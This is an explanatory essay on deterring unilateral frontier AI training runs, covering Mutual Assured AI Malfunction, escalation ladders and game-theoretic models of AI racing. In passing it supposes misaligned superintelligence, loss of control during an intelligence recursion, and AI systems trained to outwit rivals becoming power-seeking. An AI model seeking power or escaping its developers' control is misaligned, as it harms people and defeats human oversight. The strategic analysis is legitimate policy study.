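# Does deterring unilateral frontier AI training runs buy time for safety work, or encourage states to defect?

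## What does it mean to deter an AI training run?

Since 2023, several strategists and AI researchers have argued that states should threaten force to keep one another from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built such a system or has a reliable way to ensure it would do what its makers want. Supporters hope the threat would hold every country back while researchers look for such a method. Critics expect a threatened country to speed up or hide its work instead. Most of the argument's vocabulary comes from Cold War strategy, where words like "deterrence" have narrower meanings than in everyday speech.

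### Training runs and data centres

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. Developers start with a very large set of numbers, called the model's parameters. They feed in text and other data in batches, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the model's answers slightly better. A frontier training run produces a model at least as capable as any before it.

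For at least a decade, developers have steadily improved AI performance by using ever-larger amounts of data and computing power, as Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (an AI safety researcher, a former head of Google and an AI executive), reports that investment in training doubled every year for most of that time. No single chip can do this much computation in a reasonable time, so developers split the work over many thousands of chips. These chips have to exchange results continually, so they sit close together, with a power supply and cooling plant large enough to support them.

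A threat against a frontier training run has a physical target, a data centre that is expensive, slow to build and visible from a satellite. If the data centre stands above ground, no one can at present defend it against hypersonic missiles. But the danger does not come only from the run. *Refining MAIM* (2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) essay on sabotage threats, points out that developers can raise a model's abilities considerably after the main computation has finished, through further training and through software that lets the model act as an agent. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms will probably, in the long run, put superintelligence within reach of widely available hardware. Threats against big training runs can therefore work only while the dangerous steps in AI development still require such runs.

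### Why success and failure both frighten a rival

Suppose state B builds a superintelligence and keeps it under control. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that B could then gain a "strategic monopoly", dominance so complete that other states survive only as long as B allows it. They worry less about any one weapon than about how fast B could invent new ones. Sensors that expose submarines anywhere in the ocean, or a missile defence that stops every retaliatory strike, would leave B's rival, state A, without a working nuclear deterrent. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could defeat such systems even if a superintelligence devised them. He may be right, but A's government will act on what it fears, and even an unfounded fear of a first strike can make a state quicker to attack.

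Now suppose that B loses control. The alignment problem is the difficulty of getting an AI system to pursue the goals that people meant to give it. A misaligned superintelligence could harm people without being hostile to them, for instance by consuming resources they need, and A's borders would not keep that harm out.

Both dangers arise in what Hendrycks and colleagues call an intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at a hundred times human pace. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. AI coding agents already do a good deal of the engineering at AI companies, but they are assisting human researchers, which falls short of a recursion. Hendrycks and colleagues think that running a recursion at full speed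 would probably lead to loss of control. A could therefore tolerate only a project that fails harmlessly, and it cannot count on that.

### Yudkowsky's 2023 proposal

The idea of stopping such a project by force reached a wide public on 29 March 2023, when TIME magazine published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been warning about superintelligent AI for some twenty years. A week earlier, an open letter had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. Yudkowsky wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exception for governments or militaries. He also wanted states to shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips that do most AI training), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improve.

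Yudkowsky argued that if a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of nuclear war. Critics objected that treaties normally bind only the countries that sign them. Yudkowsky agreed that striking a nonmember would be extraordinary, but cited Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent.

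Researchers at MIRI, which Yudkowsky co-founded, have since drafted terms for a halt that would leave today's safe applications in use (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). Hendrycks and colleagues kept the threat but dropped the need for a treaty. Under their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage the projects behind them. In this debate, sabotage means any deliberate disruption of a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a missile strike.

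### Denial and punishment

Freedman, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of a 2021 volume on deterrence, defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take a specified step by convincing B that the likely losses exceed the gains. Deterrence therefore depends on what B believes, and McCallion (2025), in *Grand Strategy*, stresses that B must see that A has both the capability and the will to carry out the threat. The red line is the activity or threshold that would trigger A's response.

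One state can deter another from taking a step by making the step likely to fail, which is called denial, or by threatening harm beyond that failure, which is called punishment. For example, a state could deter an invasion of its neighbour by arming the neighbour to repel it (denial) or by threatening the invader with economic sanctions (punishment). Against a training run, denial would mean corrupting the data or the half-trained model, wrecking the cooling system or bombing the building, so that the run doesn't produce a superintelligence. Punishment might mean sanctions or attacks on targets unrelated to AI.

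Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation writes in the same volume that most classic studies judge denial more reliable than punishment. Troops in an invader's path show that the defender cares about the territory, whereas an aggressor can convince itself that a threatened punishment will never come. It is doubtful how far this applies to AI. Soldiers defending a border wait for the other side to attack, but when A denies B a training run, A acts inside B's territory, against B's property, and in peacetime. This is denial with respect to the project, but B's government may well see it as the start of a war, so B can doubt that A will go through with it, just as it would doubt a threat of punishment.

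### Compellence and preventive attack

A deterrent threat is meant to keep its target from starting something. Compellence, a term from the strategist Thomas Schelling, means using threats or limited force to make the target stop or undo what it has already begun. *Credible Commitments*, a text on threats and promises, gives the example of North Korea, which a state might try to deter from pursuing a nuclear programme or compel to abandon one. The deterrer can set up a tripwire and wait, while the compeller has to move first and keep up the pressure until the target gives way. According to an analysis from the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, another mark of compellence is that the target has to back down publicly.

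According to *Credible Commitments*, threats in practice suit deterrence and promises suit compellence. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 fits this pattern fairly well. John F. Kennedy got the Soviet missiles out of Cuba with a blockade and the threat of invasion, but he also agreed not to invade the island and to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, and it does not depend on the target's cooperation. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguishes taking what you want from making someone give it to you. Violence coerces only if the victim can see it coming and can avoid it by giving in. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the early 1960s, when the United States weighed crippling China's nuclear programme. A strike would have aimed to remove the programme, whatever Beijing decided to do.

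AI development is hard to fit into any one of these categories because it has no clear starting point. B's companies are training models now and will train larger ones next year, and the models are gradually becoming more useful to AI researchers. Suppose A announces that it will sabotage any intelligence recursion. This is deterrence as long as B has not begun one. But B is already building the data centres and models that a recursion would need, and if A insists that B halt that work or admit inspectors, A has moved on to compellence. If A then decides that B is too close and corrupts the next run without warning, that is a preventive attack. The hackers might do the same thing in each case, but the cases differ in what A said beforehand and what B could have done to avoid the sabotage.

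Covert sabotage fits poorly with deterrence. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that hackers could quietly degrade a run so that the finished model performs poorly, and they see an advantage in training being unpredictable enough to hide the interference. They also want each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge. These aims conflict. If B blames the poor result on a bug, it learns nothing about A's red line and will probably run the training again. And when a state has to use force because its target refused to comply, deterrence has by definition failed, according to the Atlantic Council analysis. Repeated sabotage might still delay superintelligence, but by wearing the project down rather than by deterring B.

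### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when a step that one state takes to protect itself looks to a rival like preparation for attack, so the rival responds in kind and both end up less secure. Missile defence was a Cold War example. A country that could shoot down incoming missiles might strike first without fearing retaliation, so its rival had to allow for that even if the defences were only meant to protect cities. The United States and the Soviet Union limited such defences by treaty in 1972.

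Rendall and colleagues see the same trap in AI. If governments come to believe that the first state to reach superintelligence could take over the world, they may race even though each would rather not. They find little public sign that China is racing to superintelligence, but warn that it may feel compelled to if American talk of a race takes hold. Threats of sabotage can feed the same suspicion, because the tools that let state A break into state B's data centres to stop a bid for dominance would also let A cripple B while A pressed ahead.

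### Two answers

On one view, deterrence buys time. A state that expects its rivals to disable its project before completion has little reason to start one, and Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the resulting stalemate could postpone superintelligence without lengthy treaty negotiations. The threat would also give states leverage to demand inspections. In the meantime, safety research could catch up, and so could verification, the methods states use to check that others are keeping to agreed limits.

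The opposing view is that the threat encourages states to defect, meaning that they accelerate AI development, openly or in secret, when others demand restraint or after agreeing to it. MIRI argues that sabotage can probably slow a project but not stop it, and that the prospect of delay will not deter a government that believes its survival or world dominance is at stake. Such a government has reason to hide its project, protect it or speed it up. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), also from MIRI, judges the risk of catastrophe unacceptable in a world where countries slow AI through sabotage and deterrence. Game theorists have tried to model when a threat leads a state to hold back and when it leads the state to defect.

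### Usable time

Both answers depend on time, but a delay counts as usable time only if no one reaches the forbidden capability, relevant safety research can proceed, and developers adopt its results.

A hypothetical case shows how a delay can meet the first condition and fail the others. A and B are each a year away from an intelligence recursion, and sabotage sets both back by twelve months. Neither starts one in those extra months. But both governments, now afraid of spies, have closed their laboratories to outsiders, and safety researchers cannot use the most capable models for the first nine months, which leaves three months for their work. If a new method for controlling AI needs six months of testing before a developer will build it into a model, nothing the researchers find during the delay will be in place when it ends.

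A also needs B to adopt any solution to the alignment problem, since a superintelligence that escapes B's control endangers A as well. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that states have the same incentive to share alignment solutions. They expect a race to make this harder, because it promotes secrecy and draws time and money away from safety research.

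Some estimates of how much usable time safety researchers need run to decades. Yudkowsky noted in 2023 that AI had taken more than sixty years to reach its then-current abilities, and thought that making superhuman AI safe could reasonably take at least half as long. By that estimate, a one-year delay would supply about a thirtieth of the time researchers need, even if every day of it were usable.

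## How is the threat of sabotage supposed to buy time?

Hendrycks and colleagues proposed MAIM after rejecting two other plans. They doubted that a voluntary worldwide halt would hold between rivals, and they opposed an American crash programme, modelled on the wartime Manhattan Project, to build a superintelligence first and dictate terms to everyone else. Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja (2025) give some of the reasons in a podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI*. The United States cannot count on a large lead over China and could not hide such a programme. Satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert, and people would notice if several hundred top researchers vanished. Under MAIM, this same visibility is meant to give states a reason to hold back.

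### From fear to restraint

If state B tries to build a superintelligence, success and failure would both endanger state A, so A has a motive to intervene. A also has the means, according to *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics by the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs. Frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in buildings too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is so fragile that a powerful state could block it for months or years.

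B expects that A would disable its project before completion, so it decides not to spend billions starting one. A reasons the same way about its own prospects, and neither state makes a bid for dominance.

If the threat works perfectly, nobody sabotages anything, and the time gained comes from projects that governments decide against. A deterred state gives up trying to reach superintelligence alone, and in particular the intelligence recursion that might take it there, but it does not have to give up AI. Hendrycks expects companies to keep competing as fast as they can, and states to compete in robotics, chips and drones.

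The name MAIM alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which either superpower could destroy the other even after being attacked. The resemblance is loose, because MAD rests on retaliation, whereas under MAIM a state acts before its rival has harmed it. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme, though most of what they describe is closer to preventive attack, since a half-built AI poses no immediate threat.

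They also argue that MAIM, unlike retaliation, does not require anyone to know who carried out the sabotage. That seems right for denial, because a project that keeps failing is a poor investment whoever is responsible. But B will not be deterred if it thinks the failures are bugs.

### The escalation ladder

An escalation ladder is a sequence of hostile steps, each more serious than the one before. Hendrycks and colleagues put espionage at the bottom, since a state has to find out what its rival is doing before it can decide whether to interfere. The second step is covert sabotage, which degrades a project without revealing who did it. The third is cyberattacks that the victim can see, and the fourth is physical strikes on data centres. The top step is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens or attacks things unrelated to AI. The three authors think physical strikes are probably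 unnecessary, and Hendrycks called them "pretty needless" in the interview.

The escalation ladder gives A a way to object without starting a war, and each step is a warning about the next. This works only if both governments understand the ladder in roughly the same way. If B mistakes a limited cyberattack on one project for the start of a general assault, the ladder has made matters worse.

The steps below the top of the ladder work by denial, but the top works by punishment, so B would still have something to fear even if it protected its data centres against every kind of sabotage. B could also threaten to escalate in return, which is one reason critics doubt that A would go very far up the ladder.

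### Keeping the standoff steady

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would have to work to keep the standoff stable. They want AI powers to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They regard burying a giant data centre as slow, extremely expensive and no protection against hackers or disloyal staff. Even so, a rumour that B was burying one could convince A that it had to act soon.

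Hendrycks extends the point to computer security. He thinks securing American AI companies against Chinese spies would take many years, damage their competitiveness and leave the world less stable, because China would then know less about what the companies were doing. This is a lot to ask of a government, which would have to leave its most valuable technology open to interference to reassure the country most likely to interfere with it.

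They also recommend building large data centres in remote places. Nuclear planners once practised "city avoidance", aiming at military bases rather than populations, and Hendrycks would like the same for AI. He gives the example of a power plant that supplies both a data centre and a city, where an attack on the plant would also cut off the city's electricity. Remote sites would save lives in an attack, but they would also make an attack easier to order. For a supporter of MAIM that is partly an advantage, since a threat is easier to believe when carrying it out would harm fewer people.

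The remaining measure is transparency, which most directly affects how long the standoff can last. A needs to tell a data centre that serves ordinary customers from one that is running an intelligence recursion, or it may attack the wrong one. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the Open Skies Treaty, which let its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. They suggest that AI systems might eventually act as inspectors, examining code on site and reporting only whether the facility complies, so that B would not have to expose its secrets to foreign experts. They admit this is speculative. Whether anyone can define and detect a forbidden project well enough is a separate dispute.

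### How long the delay lasts and how it ends

*Superintelligence Strategy* says the net effect of the threat may be a stalemate that "postpones the emergence of superintelligence", but the stalemate is not intended to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja write of holding off destabilising projects "for some years", until states can move to a form of deterrence that they can verify. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that safe superhuman AI could take thirty years of work will find that short.

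In their conclusion, Hendrycks and colleagues describe where they intend the standoff to lead. They write that their proposed measures "do not halt but stabilize progress". While the standoff holds, ordinary AI spreads through the economy and makes countries richer. Leaders then have more to gain from trade and more to lose from conflict, and relations between the rivals improve. States could then begin a "slow, multilaterally supervised intelligence recursion", accepting only a low level of risk and agreeing beforehand how to share the benefits.

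Under MAIM, a state that attempts the recursion alone triggers sabotage, but the plan is for states to reach superintelligence by running the same recursion together and slowly. MAIM therefore differs considerably from a ban, since its supporters object to who would run the recursion, how fast, and with how much risk.

The least certain part of the plan is that relations between the states will improve. Growth may well give leaders a reason to avoid war, and the Cold War superpowers signed arms treaties while aiming missiles at each other. But growth could just as easily pay for a larger AI project, and it isn't obvious that two governments will learn to trust each other while each prepares to break into the other's data centres. If relations don't improve, the threat remains and the states have no agreed way to end it. The plan involves safety research mainly because it calls for a low tolerance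 for risk. If the states took that seriously, they would have to wait until researchers could show that the next step was safe, which might take much longer than the diplomacy.

### Forecast or recommendation?

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, finds two claims about artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *Superintelligence Strategy* that its critics have often confused. The descriptive claim is that threats of sabotage already restrain states, or will do so by default. The normative claim is that states ought to preserve and strengthen this condition because it is the safest likely way to superintelligence. A person can accept either claim without the other, for example by welcoming a standoff but doubting that it will happen.

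Hendrycks and colleagues vary in how strongly they claim that MAIM describes the world. In one place they write that it "already describes the strategic picture"; elsewhere they write that the world is approaching such a dynamic, or that MAIM "may soon exist". Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues in March 2025 that he was describing where the world might be later, and that he was not claiming China currently thought in these terms. That statement fits best with the weakest version of the claim.

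*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) observes that MAIM can deter governments only if they already believe in it. By Hendrycks's own account, the deterrent mostly did not exist in 2025, although it is fair to say that the means of sabotage did.

The idea has since moved closer to government. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, examines how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks, could shape competition between the United States and China. According to TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, CNAS author Jacob Stokes, a former national security official, considers sabotage and cyberattack as ways to stop a leading state, with missile strikes as the last and most dangerous option. Strategists are therefore discussing the escalation ladder,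 but this doesn't show that any government has adopted it.

Delaney tries to quantify the descriptive claim, taking the United States as the leader and China as the state that might intervene. He gives about a 70% chance that China expects a near-total loss of power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives about a 60% chance that it takes action that delays American AI by at least six months. If it does, he gives about a 60% chance that the United States backs down. Multiplying these gives roughly 25%, which he describes as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months.

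On his own definitions, though, the second step already includes the six-month delay. The chance of the delay alone is therefore about 42% (0.7 × 0.6), and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. The difference between the two figures covers cases where China damages American projects but the Americans continue anyway, which would yield some extra months but no standoff. All three inputs are one researcher's judgement, so the distinction between a delay and a standoff matters more than the exact figures.

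A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post presenting the case for MAIM, made a different complaint about the normative claim. The commenter felt that the argument kept describing what its proponents wanted as inevitable, as if predicting it would make it happen. Hendrycks and colleagues deny advocating attacks, but the complaint has some merit. By their own reasoning, the standoff begins when enough governments recognise it, and publishing the argument is one way to get them to do so.

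Delaney thinks reasonable people can disagree about whether to want a standoff, because the answer depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a slowdown would improve the odds of solving alignment, and how one values a future shared between the United States and China compared with one dominated by the United States. Someone who thinks alignment is nearly hopeless without a long pause may accept a considerable risk of escalation to get one, but there is little reason to do so if one expects alignment to be fairly easy.

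### Does the danger come from MAIM or from the race?

Critics at RAND and elsewhere warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, or panic after a sudden breakthrough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even prefer outright war once it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM makes the same situation less volatile through measures such as an agreed escalation ladder, talks about red lines and mutual inspection.

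This reply works only if frightened states would attack one another anyway. Otherwise, advertising the threat would create a new danger. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over a nuclear-armed rival's seemingly harmless activity, though they think either might take the risk if the other's intelligence explosion were obvious. That suggests Hendrycks and Khoja's argument is stronger late in a race than early on, when policymakers may still dismiss superintelligence as science fiction.

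Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent superintelligence. Critics had pointed out that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that A can aim its threats at the riskiest methods, especially an intelligence recursion, and so push a determined B towards safer ones. They add that B would have to divert money from research to protection, and that if B ignored warnings and refused to negotiate, A would at least know what kind of rival it faced. The first two effects could slow B somewhat. The third would give A information, though possibly when A is most tempted to use force.

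Hendrycks and Khoja's most important argument for usable time is that the threat of sabotage gives states a strong reason to accept verification. Governments would otherwise be slow to let foreign inspectors into their data centres, but B may prefer inspection to having A guess what is inside. Once inspections begin, A can draw red lines earlier and more precisely, and both states can sign agreements that they have some means of enforcing. Deterrence would then be an "organic pathway" to cooperation that starts with what each state can do alone.

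Delaney argues that a standoff can last for years only if each side is confident that the other is complying, because otherwise both feel pressure to defect first. That confidence requires verification, but states need the standoff to hold while they build the inspection system. The plan can work if the first crude threats hold for long enough to do that, but probably not if they hold for only a few months.

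### Slowing both sides

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare deterrence with racing, by which they mean speeding up one's own AI development to reach AGI before others. (They set the bar for AGI higher than CNAS does, at the level of the most competent humans in every cognitive domain.) Both strategies involve slowing the rival, but a state that races also speeds itself up, whereas mutual deterrence slows both sides.

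They use a simple game between two states to explain why racing is attractive. Each outcome has a score for each player, but only the order of the scores is meant to matter.

| What the two states do | Scores as advocates of racing see them | Scores after Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's objections |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 each | 3 each |
| One races alone | 4 for the racer, 0 for the other | 3 for the racer, 0 for the other |
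| Both race | 2 each | 1 each |

On the first set of scores, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the score for a shared race, because it could cause catastrophes, and the score for racing alone, because the leader might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone then scores no better than mutual restraint. But a state that holds back while its rival races still gets nothing, so a government that fears this outcome could still race. Deterrence could help by making the rival less likely to race.

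Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also explain why a slowdown should help safety research. If racing doubles the speed of AI development, researchers have half as long to study and work with each generation of AI before a more capable one replaces it. Advocates of racing reply that safety research depends on more capable AI, both to study and to use as an assistant. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research, but answer that laws, treaties and institutions also need time to develop, and that better AI cannot speed these up very much.

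Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't expect deterrence to work forever, because developers will eventually manage without big data centres, partly by learning to spread training across many sites. They are also unsure whether the delay is worth it, since deterrence and a race both risk nuclear escalation and they cannot say which risk is greater. They also worry that states in a long standoff may train their best AI systems to watch, outwit and push back against a foreign enemy, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. The delay would then give researchers more time to work on alignment, but also give governments a reason to build AI that is harder to align. They leave open which effect would be larger.

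## When does a threat make racing less attractive, and when more?

A government deciding whether to race has to compare what it expects from racing, given that a rival may stop it, with what it expects from holding back. A threat of sabotage can change both expectations, and not always in the direction intended. A short inequality illustrates this. It does not come from a published model, and its numbers are invented.

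### What a threat has to change

Suppose a state gains G if it defects and its rival fails to stop it, and loses P if the rival succeeds. Restraint is worth R, and q is the chance, as the state sees it, that the rival will stop it. Restraint wins when

(1 − q)G − qP < R

or, rearranged, when q is greater than (G − R) / (G + P).

| Gain from defecting (G) | Loss if stopped (P) | Value of restraint (R) | Restraint wins if q exceeds |
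|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 10 | −10 | 1.00 |

In the top row, a state whose attempt fails loses little more than the money it spent, so the rival has to convince it that sabotage would succeed more than nine times in ten. Heavier punishment lowers the required chance to one in two. Making restraint more attractive by raising R 30 points also lowers the required chance, from 0.91 to 0.64, without a harsher threat.

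The bottom row shows how a threat can be self-defeating. If the state thinks its rival will attack anyway, or will use the lull to pull ahead, R falls. Once restraint is as bad as being stopped, q would have to exceed 1 for any threat of sabotage to work, which is impossible. This is the critics' objection that a state loses about as much by halting its project as by having it sabotaged.

A larger prize also makes racing harder to deter. If G is 1,000 instead of 100, deterrence requires a q of 0.91 even with a penalty of 100. If superintelligence is a route to total dominance, as some people describe it, then racing to build it would be very hard to deter.

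The inequality uses a fixed probability for the rival's behaviour. But the rival faces the same choice, and each state's best option depends on what it expects the other to do.

### Dilemma or coordination game?

The RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) simplifies the race to a game between two countries. It treats AGI as less advanced than superintelligence but sharply different from existing AI. Each country chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and a faster pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI first.

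Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- A is what the first country to develop AGI receives.
- B is what the other country receives, mainly from adopting AGI afterwards.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either accelerates. It covers loss of control, misuse and war between great powers.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace still finishes first against an accelerating rival. It is less than one half.

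If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. A country's expected payoffs are then as follows.

| | Rival stays at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Country stays at baseline | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| Country accelerates | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If the rival stays at baseline, the country raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. That gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but the country also exposes itself to the loss c. If the rival accelerates, doing the same is still worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), but c no longer counts against it because the rival has already exposed both countries to that loss.

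If (0.5 − x)(A − B) exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by accelerating no matter what the other does, even though both would be better off if neither did. If c is larger, they are in a coordination game, where each wants to match the other. Mutual restraint is then an equilibrium, meaning neither country can gain by changing course alone.

Some invented numbers show how a threat could move two countries between these games. Let A be 100 and c be 8.

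| | (0.5 − x)(A − B) | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Hold back alone | Both accelerate | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threat (x = 0.3, B = 40) | 12 | 70 | 74 | 50 | 62 | Dilemma |
| Threat slows the racer (x = 0.4, B = 40) | 6 | 70 | 68 | 56 | 62 | Coordination |
| Threat also makes losing look worse (x = 0.4, B = 10) | 9 | 55 | 56 | 38 | 47 | Dilemma |

The RAND model does not include sabotage, but x is a natural way to represent it, since disrupting a racing country's data centres makes that country less likely to finish first. Raising x from 0.3 to 0.4 is enough to make mutual restraint stable. But a government threatened with sabotage may also conclude that its rival is hostile and would treat a loser badly. If that fear lowers B from 40 to 10, the dilemma returns, because coming second now looks so much worse that racing is the better choice even though the threat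 slows the racer as much as before.

Mutual acceleration is an equilibrium in all three rows. Even when the threat has produced a coordination game, a country facing an accelerating rival gets 62 by accelerating and only 56 by holding back. Accelerating gains it 6 whatever the rival does, while holding back saves it 8 only if the rival holds back too. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the country puts the chance of the rival's restraint above 6/8, or 75%, which is a high level of confidence to have in a government that is threatening to wreck its data centres.

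Mutual acceleration stops being an equilibrium only if x rises above one half, meaning that racing makes a country less likely to finish first. Abraham and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and without sabotage it is. But supporters of MAIM expect any bid for dominance to end in a disabled project, which would come close to meeting this condition. If x were 0.6 in the example, accelerating would leave a country 6 points worse off even against a racing rival. So it matters a great deal whether sabotage only reduces a racer's lead or puts the racer behind a more careful competitor.

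### Why a one-time prize weakens retaliation

Governments can revisit their decisions every year, and in many repeated games the prospect of retaliation deters defection. Under a strategy called a grim trigger, each country holds back as long as the other does, then races permanently after the first defection. Such threats can sustain cooperation when the players care enough about the future and don't know when the game will end.

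AGI complicates deterrence through retaliation because it arrives only once. In the repeated version of the RAND model, each round either produces AGI, which ends the game, or yields only the ordinary returns from improving AI. A country that defects in the round when AGI arrives therefore never faces retaliation.

Suppose the payoffs are those in the "no threat" row and, for simplicity, that ordinary returns are the same at either pace. Two countries that keep holding back can each expect 70. A country that defects can expect 74 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive, the rival retaliates, both race from then on, and the defector's expectation drops to 62. Defecting is therefore the better choice only if the chance of AGI arriving in that round is above two-thirds. Although the game is a dilemma when played once, countries that play it repeatedly can keep holding back while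 AGI looks distant. Their restraint fails when AGI is close, which is when a dangerous project matters most.

A round is best understood as the time between one country's defection and the other's response, so slow detection harms cooperation in the same way as AGI being close. Abraham and colleagues show that when AGI is very unlikely in any one round, cooperation can last if two restrained countries earn more before AGI arrives than two racing ones. It is far from obvious that they would, given how much money companies make from more capable models.

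Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study retaliation in a race where two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of safety. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

Two firms are pacing when both advance no faster than safety research. Unless the risk of disaster is very high, the threat of a permanent race can sustain permanent pacing only if both firms would rather pace forever than race forever. At low risk they would rather race, so the threat does not deter them. If firms can hide their progress for a while, a defector can build a lead that its rival never closes. At intermediate risk, pacing therefore collapses if detection takes longer than a certain time. At high risk, pacing can be sustained however long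 detection takes, although mutual racing is still also an equilibrium when progress is hidden.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds inspections that cost money. A leading country and a follower agree to pause, but either may secretly advance, and a country that discovers the cheating in time can resume its own project. Gan's illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for keeping the agreement, 3.2 for cheating successfully and 1.0 for an open race, which is also the payoff for a cheat who is caught in time. With these payoffs in the inequality above, detection needs to succeed only about 32% of the time to deter cheating.

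This is much lower than 91% because restraint is already worth nearly as much as successful cheating. However, a secret advance would still succeed 68% of the time at that level of inspection, so a country that cannot tolerate even one success would need far more inspection.

The requirement also rises during the pause because growing computing power lets a cheating follower catch up faster. In Gan's example, catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 5.7 months after two years. Inspectors have to work faster to leave time for a response, and after about 19 months the burden of the inspections needed for deterrence outweighs the agreement's value to the countries. Gan notes that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence, so the 19-month figure illustrates a mechanism and doesn't predict how long a real agreement would last.

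### Racing at an expected loss

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a danger, however large, won't restrain everyone if it falls equally on the state that races and the state that waits.

The first state to deploy AGI, the leader, pays a development cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and produces a value V, of which the other state, the follower, receives a share S. If the AI is unsafe, both states lose D. Their expected payoffs are:

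Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a state compares leading with following. The state therefore prefers to lead whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I.

For example, let V be 80, π be 0.5, D be 100 and I be 10, and suppose the follower gains nothing. The leader's expected payoff is 40 − 50 − 10 = −20, and the follower's is −50. A state that believes its rival is about to deploy will therefore deploy first, because it expects to lose 30 less than if it followed. If D is ten times larger, the leader expects to lose 470 and the follower 500. The difference is still 30, so the state still deploys first.

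Tan calls the range of values of V in which this happens the "suicide region". In the example, it runs from 20, where leading starts to beat following, to 120, where deployment becomes worthwhile in its own right. Raising D to 1,000 moves the upper end to 1,020. A greater danger does not stop the race but makes the winner more likely to regret it. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a related result in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, companies race in large enough markets even when achieving AGI has a negative expected value.

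Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that refrains from striking first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive. A state that refrains from racing has no such protection from a rival's unsafe AI.

Fear of catastrophe can speed up a race if a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. If it gives itself a 0.5 chance of avoiding catastrophe and its rival 0.4, leading has an additional benefit of 0.1 × D, where D is the harm a catastrophe would do. The government that expects the most harm therefore has the strongest reason to hurry. A serious accident could also speed up the race by convincing both sides that D is larger than they had thought.

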